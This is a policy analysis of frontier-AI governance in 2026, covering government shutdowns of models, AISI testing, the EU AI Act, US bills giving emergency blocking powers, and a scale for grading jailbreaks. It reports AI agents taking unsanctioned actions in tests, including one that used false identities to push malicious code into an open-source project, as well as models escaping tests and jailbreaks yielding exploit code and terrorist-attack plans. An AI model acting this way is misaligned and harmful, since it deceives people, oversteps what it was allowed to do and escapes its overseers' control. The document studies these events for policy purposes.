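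It has also published its own mistakes. In late July AISI ran 122 cyber tests and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them, 17 by agents using Mythos 5 and two by agents using GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, invented false identities online and tried to persuade a maintainer to approve the code. The attempt failed, and eWeek reports that AISI found no real-world harm. The institute had allowed internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters to see the most the models could do, so the results are a poor guide to what ordinary customers would see, but they show that government testing can be dangerous.

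A company can also stop cooperating. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without first giving it to AISI, although similar American organisations had received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the *Financial Times*, says this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. British officials reportedly saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. Anthropic did not reply to ITPro's request for comment, and it is unclear whether the US government played any part in the decision. The Cabinet Office responded that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only a week earlier.

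By 12 October AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The department did not say what role the US government had played. If AISI now needs some form of US consent to see American models, its access depends on the US government as well as on its relationship with the companies.

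### Whether Britain should pass a law

AISI cannot block a release. If its testers think a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees, the developer decides whether to release it. In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, incident reports, or action when the two sides' safety assessments differ. The committee listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of any legal power to obtain a model or halt its deployment.

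Members of the House of Lords had already asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

Ministers have been inconsistent about this. In October Narayan said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." That month the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and power companies. Smith (2026) argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause could make an AI developer anywhere in the world a "critical supplier" if, for example, a British energy company used its model. The government could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose penalties. Smith is a critic of the clause, and the Cabinet Office had described its plans more modestly, saying it was considering how to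 strengthen the bill against AI risks.

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had just called for testing before release to become normal. Reynolds worried that Britain might lose "access to the frontier models" if it took such a step (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials reportedly also feared that AISI could lose its early access if Britain created a regulator. Liam Byrne, who chairs the MPs' committee, replied that Parliament could still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

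Some evidence supports Reynolds's worry. Smith reports that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. But Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so something other than such a law must explain most of its 7%. The EU figure is only four percentage points higher, which suggests that the AI Act has at most a modest effect.

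The Mythos 5.1 case also weakens the argument for relying on goodwill, because AISI lost access even though Britain had passed no new law. A company that refuses to let AISI test a model currently loses nothing in Britain, but under a law like the one Byrne wants, it would lose its British customers. That might not persuade a company that earns most of its money elsewhere, and Britain would also suffer if the company left.

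### The European Union's duties on developers

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. Under Article 51 of the Act, officials presume that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's reporting rule. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using published criteria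 that include the model's abilities and number of users.

The developer then has to assess and reduce several kinds of risk, including hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and help with biological or nuclear weapons. This is much broader than Trump's June order, which defines a covered model only by its hacking ability. Most of the relevant companies have signed a code of practice that sets out how to comply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral among the signatories.

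These duties took effect in August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers, could only deal with developers informally. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to a model for testing and require changes. It can also make a developer restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

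The European Commission still calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and said in the summer that it would continue or intensify them. So enforcement has probably begun with meetings, and a fine in the first few months would be surprising. The AI Office has also set up confidential channels through which whistleblowers, and businesses that build on a developer's model, might tell it things that the developer would not.

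Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The company can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and national security remains the responsibility of each member state. If a developer sells the same model to the public and to an army, the Act still covers the public version but not a special version that only the army uses. A European defence ministry could therefore demand an "all lawful uses" clause, as Hegseth did, and the AI Office would have no role in the dispute.

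### China's published and unpublished controls

China requires companies to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion before offering them to the public. Under interim rules in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The output must uphold "core socialist values". The rules do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so they leave much the same gap for internal models as Trump's order does.

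China has also published rules on outbound investment, which took effect on 1 July 2026. They restrict "dispatching technical personnel across borders", according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. The rules could make it harder for a Chinese start-up to move its engineers abroad as part of a deal with a foreign company.

The limits on individual travel are known only from the press. On 26 May Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad (Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026)). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that companies were asking researchers to hand in their passports. The Decoder's *China reportedly now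 requires top AI researchers to get permission* traces the policy back to March 2025, when Beijing reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States for fear of leaks, theft and poaching. Both articles rely on Bloomberg for the new restrictions, so neither independently confirms them.

If the reports are right, China and the United States both worry about the knowledge researchers could take elsewhere. Lutnick's order would have denied Anthropic's foreign staff access to the company's own models, and Chinese officials are trying to keep their researchers in the country.

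Much less is public about how the Chinese military buys AI. Reuters reported in 2025 that tenders from the armed forces mentioned DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so the military can use the models without asking, and the tenders do not show that the company agreed to supply them. A dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon would be hard to have over such a model, because the developer can withhold only its help and future versions. Chinese companies also generally have less room to refuse the state. A 2017 law, for example, requires organisations to support national intelligence work.

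### The "kill switch" argument

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, its customers in allied countries lost access along with everyone else. Several French politicians reacted angrily. Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament, called the shutdown a "kill switch" and said it disproved claims that Washington would never cut off digital services to Europe. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, talked of "a digital colony of the U.S." A European Commission spokesman said the episode further showed that Europe needed more technological sovereignty, but warned against discriminating against partners.

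Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, collects these reactions in *The Anthropic episode*, an opinion article that argues against the "kill switch" reading. He points out that officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users, including Americans. They turned to export controls because no other law could stop the models as quickly. Export controls distinguish between Americans and foreigners, so he sees the nationality rule as a by-product of the law they used.

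Lutnick reportedly told Amodei that the goal was to take the models offline, which supports this reading. But Christakis criticises the process for its secret evidence, the reported 90-minute deadline and the failure to warn allies. He also thinks nationality is a poor way to sort safe users from dangerous ones, since the order applied to a French engineer protecting a hospital but not to an American criminal.

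Elly Rostoum took nearly the opposite view in an article for CEPA, a think tank focused on relations between Europe and the United States. She wrote that Washington had decided to "fire a kill switch" and had shown that access to AI is "a foreign policy lever". In her view, allies that build their operations on American models are vulnerable because they depend on them.

Christakis is probably right about the motive. Leverage normally involves a demand, and there is no sign that the administration wanted anything from Europe in exchange for turning the models back on. But he accepts that the dependence is real, and what happened later in June gives Europeans a better reason to worry than the shutdown itself. Lutnick first eased the controls on Mythos 5 only for American organisations, and foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait another four days. Officials may simply have found American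 organisations easier to check, but the delay left allied defenders without a model that American defenders already had.

Some Europeans responded that they were better off without these models. Christakis called this "counterproductive" as security advice, because European banks and hospitals need the same tools to find flaws before attackers do.

### What allies have done since

Germany is setting up its own AI security institute, modelled partly on the British one. LawAI dates the decision to 8 June, four days before Lutnick's letter, which suggests it was not a response to the shutdown. A small core team was working by early August and was already exchanging technical information with Britain, France and the EU's AI Office. Proposals for its budget mostly range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year. The government has not settled its location, legal form or exact remit.

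The team draws on Germany's cybersecurity office and its network regulator, both of which have enforcement powers. LawAI warns that a developer may not want to show an unreleased model to people who could pass what they learn to a regulator, and recommends that the institute share only general findings with those authorities. British officials have the same worry about making AISI a regulator or putting it too close to one.

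Britain has promised £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other on responding to incidents involving AI agents. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) presented the programmes as a response to fast-improving models and to several such incidents over the summer. He did not mention the June shutdown. The MPs' committee is collecting evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety.

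None of this would have kept Fable 5 running in Europe, because an institute that tests American models cannot supply a replacement when Washington blocks one. Britain may become more dependent on foreign AI. Two government pilots used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 potential flaws in public systems, and the Cabinet Office plans to extend the work. Britain has no developer of general-purpose models of its own, as Smith notes, so it will probably rely on foreign companies for much of this work. Supporting Mistral, as Bardella suggested, would address the problem more directly, but only if Mistral could make models good enough to replace the American ones.

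### Rules, notice, evidence and appeal

| | United States | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules | A three-page order; the detailed framework is secret | No law on frontier models | The AI Act, a code of practice and guidelines | Registration and investment rules, but not the reported travel limits |
| Notice to the developer | An afternoon for Fable 5; about a month of talks for GPT-5.6 | AISI has no power to block a model | Preliminary findings and a chance to respond before a fine | None reported for the travel limits |
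| Evidence | Mostly unpublished in the 2026 cases | AISI publishes many test results | The developer sees the preliminary findings | No public evidence for the travel limits |
| Appeal | Courts for formal orders; no clear route for informal requests | No binding decision to appeal against | Court of Justice of the European Union | No known route for the travel limits |

On paper, the EU treats developers most predictably. A company can read the threshold, argue that its model is an exception and challenge a fine in court. If the AI Office had received Amazon's report on Fable 5, it could have tested the model and, if necessary, ordered Anthropic to withdraw it from the European market for users of every nationality. Lutnick had no comparable power and had to use export law. But the AI Office has had its powers for only four months, and it is hard to know how quickly it could act on an urgent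 warning. A process with several rounds of talks could easily take too long if attackers were already using a flaw.

American protections look weaker as written, but they have been tested in court. Judge Lin ruled against the president and the defence secretary within six months of their actions, and the government had to show her its evidence. However, going to court only helps a company that receives a formal order and is willing to sue.

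Developers have the least to fear from the British approach, because AISI can embarrass a company by publishing bad results but cannot stop it from selling a model. This also gives the public less protection. In October Narayan urged developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," but he had no power to order them to comply.

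## Proposals for a legal process to block a model

In June 2026 Anthropic asked for a process, set out in law, that would be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Few people would object to those principles, but they disagree about who should test a model, how dangerous it must be before the government can block it, and what the developer can do about the decision.

Three documents are detailed enough to compare. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) came out on 2 June, the day Trump signed his executive order. Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June, two days before it had to withdraw Fable 5. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by its chief executive, Amodei, came out alongside the framework. The third document is a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat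 Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

| | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's blueprint | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer, then an outside evaluator | CAISI | Private auditors licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Power to block | Yes, in several possible forms | No | Yes, in an emergency |
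| Grounds | Missing or poor evaluations, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | None | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Time limit | A set period, unless a court agrees to more | A deadline for finishing the test | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
| Appeal | Fast court review | Nothing to appeal against | A hearing at the Commerce Department, then federal court |
| Models used only in-house | In the developer's risk reports | In periodic outside assessments | Under emergency orders |
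| What the public sees | Test summaries and the evaluator's review | The findings and the developer's response | Final orders, with redactions |

### Who tests, and what happens if they are late

Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. He wants mandatory testing by a qualified third party for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. He previously supported only transparency laws because he thought stricter rules written too early would miss the real dangers, but he says Mythos Preview showed that the dangers had arrived.

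OpenAI's proposal would also make testing mandatory once CAISI has the staff and equipment, but CAISI could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed the legal deadline for any reason, the developer could release the model without penalty.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that this rule is weakest when CAISI is busiest, and suggests a short extension instead. But OpenAI reasonably worries that, without the rule, an agency with too few testers could hold up a model by doing nothing. CAISI's $15 million budget makes that quite likely. A single extension of a few weeks, after which the developer could go ahead, would mostly solve both problems.

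Developers usually pay their outside evaluators, which gives the evaluators a reason to be lenient. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund and assigning the best ones to developers at random. Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors would have to show that they are independent of the industry, and could lose their licence if models they had verified turned out to be unsafe. Khan asks why the government shouldn't do the work itself, since there are only about five frontier developers. The government already holds the classified information that some of the tests need.

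Biometric Update reports that an earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, would put the Energy Department in charge of testing AI models, with some of the testing classified. Developers that did not take part could not deploy their models and would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, prefers the FRONTIER Act because it would license auditors and leave the technical standards out of the law, so the tests can change as models do. The auditors would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework and risk controls are good enough, but they would not pass or fail each new model. The bill is therefore much less like aircraft certification than Amodei's plan is.

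### How dangerous is too dangerous

Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser on AI, complained in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, not even the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model approved. He wrote this on 26 June, when Fable 5 was offline and OpenAI had just limited GPT-5.6.

The FRONTIER Act gives a definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

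- give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

For an emergency order, the risk must also be "present or impending". On the public evidence, the method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards would not have come close to meeting that standard.

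The bill is less clear about a model that only repeats what other models can do. It excludes information that people can get in much the same form elsewhere, but only from "a source other than a foundation model". Anthropic's main defence in June, that GPT-5.5 and other models could find the same flaws, would not fit this exclusion. Anthropic would have to argue that help from a model on general sale is "publicly available", which seems right but could be disputed. The drafters may have wanted to stop every developer from excusing its own model by citing other developers' models.

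The FRONTIER Act would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and let the Commerce Department raise this threshold but not lower it. Anthropic proposes a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, together with tests of revenue or spending. It expects dangerous models to need less computing power over time, and suggests that a threshold based on what models can do may eventually make more sense. If this is right about computing power, the Act would cover fewer of the dangerous models each year, and the department couldn't lower the threshold to include them.

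OpenAI's blueprint doesn't define "severe risk" at all, as Khan notes, although its rules on testing, whistleblowers and liability all use the term.

### Notice, evidence and the first 45 days

The most useful part of the FRONTIER Act for a developer in Anthropic's position is the procedure for emergency orders. The Commerce Secretary could start with a provisional order if he made a preliminary judgment that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Before issuing it, he would have to tell the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless he found in writing that there was no time.

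The developer would then have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. He would have to hand over everything he had relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. In June, Anthropic complained that it got only verbal evidence, so this would be a big improvement. But the secretary or an officer he picked would run the hearing, and the secretary could issue the provisional order before anyone had written a technical assessment.

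A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the secretary could not issue another on the same facts. A final order would require a full written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. A developer could ask the secretary to lift an order at any time and would get an answer within 14 days.

Under this procedure, no judge could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. If Lutnick had used this procedure and withdrawn his provisional order after the same 18 days, no court could have reviewed whether the evidence supported it.

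There is an exception for claims that the law, or the secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. A developer that accepted the law but thought the secretary was punishing it for its opinions might not qualify. Given what Judge Lin found about Hegseth's motives, Congress should probably let a court hear such claims at once.

Anthropic offers a stricter option, in which the agency would have to sue and persuade a judge before it could impose a remedy. In an emergency it could act first, but its order would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency could act only on listed violations, such as an outside evaluation that found a significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own view of the danger. These limits would protect developers well, but they might leave officials waiting for an evaluator's report when a company like Amazon calls with a warning. Anthropic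 presents the safeguards as options that Congress could combine in different ways.

The bill is also weak on publication. The secretary would have to publish final orders, with reasons for anything he blacked out. He would have to send provisional orders to congressional committees within three days but would not have to publish them, so customers who lost access to a model might still have to learn why from the press.

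The bill handles unreleased models better than OpenAI's proposal does. An emergency order under the bill could restrict development and internal use as well as release, so it could apply to a model like the ones that broke out of OpenAI's tests in July. OpenAI's proposal, which would require testing before public release, would not have covered that incident.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced within days of OpenAI's disclosure, addresses the same problem. It would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced systems, and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). If Congress passed both bills as they stand, two departments could give orders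 about the same model.

### Scoring the June finding

A legal threshold is of little use if nobody can agree whether a particular jailbreak crosses it. When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic proposed a scale for grading jailbreaks. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing. The scale has four criteria:

1. **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes someone beyond the tools they could already get, including weaker models.
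2. **Breadth:** how many different attacking tasks the same technique works for.
3. **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skilled work it takes to turn the result into an attack.
4. **Discoverability:** how easily someone could get hold of the technique.

Anthropic describes what would score low or high on each but doesn't assign numbers or say how to combine the scores. The table uses 1 for low and 5 for high, only as an illustration. The scores in the officials' column assume that Sacks was right to call the bypass a serious hole in the barrier between Fable and Mythos. The government has not published its own account that anyone could score.

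| Criterion | Anthropic's account | Officials' account | Public facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 1 | 5 | Weaker models found the same flaws, in Anthropic's own tests |
| Breadth | 1 | 4 | The technique worked on several pieces of code, all with known or planted flaws |
| Ease of weaponisation | 3 | 3 | The request was simple, but researchers did several steps by hand; in one case the model wrote exploit code |
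| Discoverability | 4 | 4 | Asking a model to fix code is an everyday request |
| Average | 2.25 | 4 | |

The two accounts differ only on what an attacker would gain, and a test on harder code could settle that. With an agreed scale, the people on the phone on 12 June would at least have known which question to ask.

Anthropic's defence also raises some of its own scores, because the more ordinary the request was, the more likely other people are to find it by accident. Discoverability can also change in a day. The technique was in a private report on 11 June, but by the following week anyone who read the news knew roughly how it worked, largely because the government had taken the model down.

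The missing rule for combining the scores matters a great deal, because a simple average could give a middling score to an easy, famous jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new. It would make more sense for the capability gain score to limit the total, so that a jailbreak scoring 1 on capability gain could never count as severe. Under that rule, the June finding would be trivial if Anthropic's account is right and very serious if the officials' account is right.

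Anthropic had an obvious interest here. The first criterion is the argument it had just made in its own defence, and a government that wanted to control any dangerous ability, whether or not rivals also had it, would choose a different one. Anthropic also placed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then in its mildest category, in which a user gets only material that the safeguards block as a precaution, but the exploit code makes that classification debatable. Amazon's part in the drafting offsets Anthropic's interest a little, since Amazon's researchers made the finding. Anthropic has invited other developers to join, but government testers should also help write a scale used to decide when the government acts.

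### Safeguards that fail at several companies

In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, reported that its investigators had obtained detailed plans for terrorist attacks from four developers' models, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, despite the models' safeguards (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*). A year earlier, GAO had concluded in *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025) that no current system was immune to misuse.

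If bypassing a model's safeguards were enough to justify blocking it, the government would have to block all four. If it blocked only one, the others' customers would be no safer, and the blocked model's developer would have good reason to suspect that officials held a grudge against it. Anthropic's framework would require officials to hold equally capable models to the same standard and forbid them to favour or penalise a developer for anything unrelated to its evaluations and the listed risks. To enforce this rule, a developer would need to see how officials had treated its rivals, which is a good reason to publish decisions not to act as well as orders.

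The finding is also outside the scope of Trump's order, which is about hacking, and of CAISI's testing agreements, which are about cyber, biological and chemical risks. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at West Point, saw no plans for anyone to measure systematically how models respond to people who ask for help with terrorism. The FRONTIER Act might not help much, because its definition covers help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons. A model that helped someone plan a bombing with ordinary explosives could fall outside it even if hundreds of people died.

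This may be a sensible limit for a power to shut down models. People have long planned bombings without AI, and a plan that an investigator judges viable may add little to what a library offers. But Congress would then need a milder way to make developers fix such failures, perhaps through fines or a duty to report them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) had asked the GAO in March to study how AI has changed what violent extremists can do, and the GAO's findings would be a better guide than the plans alone.

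### The case against an approval power

Loesel, of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, fears that any power to approve models will grow. He points to China, where a requirement that internet platforms register their algorithms grew into a power to withhold approval from chatbots. In America, he writes, the government might at first make release conditional on a safeguard against cyberweapons, but a later administration could ask a developer to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X". A company that earns nothing until it gets approval would find it hard to refuse.

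He would keep CAISI's voluntary tests, and he cites Ball and Kevin Frazier's suggestion that developers share models that have new abilities a few weeks before release.

The R Street Institute objects to Lutnick's use of export controls in June. It argues that once one administration has used them this way, any later one can use them against a company that "becomes inconvenient". It also says the order took a useful tool from people who defend networks and showed foreign customers that they could lose American models overnight.

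David Sacks, quoted by Fortune (2026), makes the more practical objection that under Amodei's idea, models would wait for approval while Chinese developers carried on. He called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

A queue for testing is a real risk in Amodei's plan, because no model could go on sale until someone had tested it. The risk is much smaller under the FRONTIER Act, which lets developers release models without prior approval and gives officials the power to stop them. Those who worry most about delay should prefer the Act's design, though officials may then discover a problem only after millions of people have the model.

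Loesel's worry about favouritism is harder to answer. But he wrote in May, when the choice still seemed to be between an approval power and none. Anthropic had been taking part in voluntary testing for nearly two years when Lutnick cut off its models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compared the June events to an informal, ad hoc evaluation process. LawAI said a federal law was urgently needed because the government had been caught by surprise and had used powers not designed for AI, without due process for the company. Most of the bills include a duty to report serious incidents, which would make such surprises less likely.

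So officials already have the discretion that Loesel fears, without the rules. Much of R Street's complaint is also about missing rules, namely the lack of published criteria, notice, and equal treatment.

But officials might block models more often if a statute clearly gave them the power to do so. An official who has to stretch an old law may hesitate because he knows a court might stop him. A statute helps developers only if it takes away the old powers when it grants the new one.

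The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other action taken on that ground. But the limit depends on the reason given for a restriction. In his June letter, Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models, and a future secretary could cite the same risk and argue that the limit did not apply. The act would also be hard to enforce against a request like the one to OpenAI over GPT-5.6, because a company rarely sues over something it has agreed to. Congress could close the first gap by extending the limit to any restriction based on a model's capabilities.

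### What the Constitution allows

Courts have not decided whether releasing a model is a form of speech. If it is, a law requiring approval before release would look like censorship in advance, which American judges distrust more than punishment afterwards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for licensing films. It held that the censor must bear the burden of proof, that any ban before a judge rules must be brief, and that the judge must rule quickly.

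The FRONTIER Act would struggle to meet the *Freedman* test because a developer could wait 45 days with no judge involved, and would then have to bring the lawsuit itself. Anthropic's option, in which the agency has to sue, fits the test much better.

The government would reply that it is regulating what a model can do, regardless of the opinions it expresses. Courts are more lenient with permit rules that don't depend on content. But in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about permits for events in a park, the Supreme Court still required clear standards for officials and court review of their decisions. The system Ball described in June, which had no known requirements, would probably fail even this easier test if it were compulsory.

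These rulings also partly answer Loesel. A law that let officials block a model over disagreement with federal policy would punish a viewpoint, which courts almost never allow. A law that let them block a model for giving help with nerve agents would be far more likely to survive a court challenge. But the rulings protect only developers willing to go to court, and in June Anthropic chose to negotiate.

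The Fifth Amendment's requirement of notice and a hearing is less of an obstacle. Courts have long let the government act first in a true emergency, if it hears the other side soon afterwards. The FRONTIER Act follows that pattern, and a secretary who claimed there was no time would have to explain why in writing.

The bill's vague terms could cause more trouble than any of these problems. It considers a model adequately safe if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Reasonable people could disagree about whether almost any frontier model meets that standard. Courts could also disagree with each other, and since 2024 they have no longer had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

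### Prospects in Congress

Congress has passed none of these proposals. Eleven AI bills cleared a committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists that bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. A narrower House bill from June would only require developers to report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026).

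In the Senate, Republican leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in court. It would also give developers a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), which relies on a Reuters report, the senators had published no text as of September and were still arguing about who would test the models.

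Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then has to start again, and Thune and Cruz will lose the positions that let them decide what the Senate votes on. The main bills have sponsors from both parties, who could easily reintroduce them. Trump would still have to sign whatever passed, unless two thirds of each house voted to override his veto.

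On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of a SAFE AI Act. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would include "targeted emergency authority" to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors are still collecting comments and have not introduced the bill.

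State law may be the hardest thing to agree on. The SAFE AI Act would let states go further than the federal rules. The FRONTIER Act would stop them from placing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. Trump wants a federal law that overrides the states. Anthropic opposes overriding them unless Congress passes a "rigorous" law, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). OpenAI wants a single national standard, and Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) called the draft behind the FRONTIER Act "a productive step forward". Trump might accept a power to block models, with limits on how he could use it, in exchange for overriding the states.

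Experience in the states suggests that Congress will pass something modest. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while those close to what companies already do had become law. Incident reporting and audits are therefore more likely to pass than aircraft-style certification. It is harder to predict whether the emergency power will pass. Companies have most reason to fear this power, but they saw in June what an administration can do without it.

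Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act quickly, its requirements would take time to come into force. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write its rules, and developers would have at least a year to publish their safety frameworks. The bill's section on state law has no such delay, so state laws could stop applying before the federal system is ready to replace them. Khan saw the same danger in OpenAI's blueprint. The size of the gap under the bill would depend partly on whether courts treat existing laws, such as California's, as the "new" obligations it forbids. Agreeing on definitions can take even longer. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and Khan notes that four years later there is still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.
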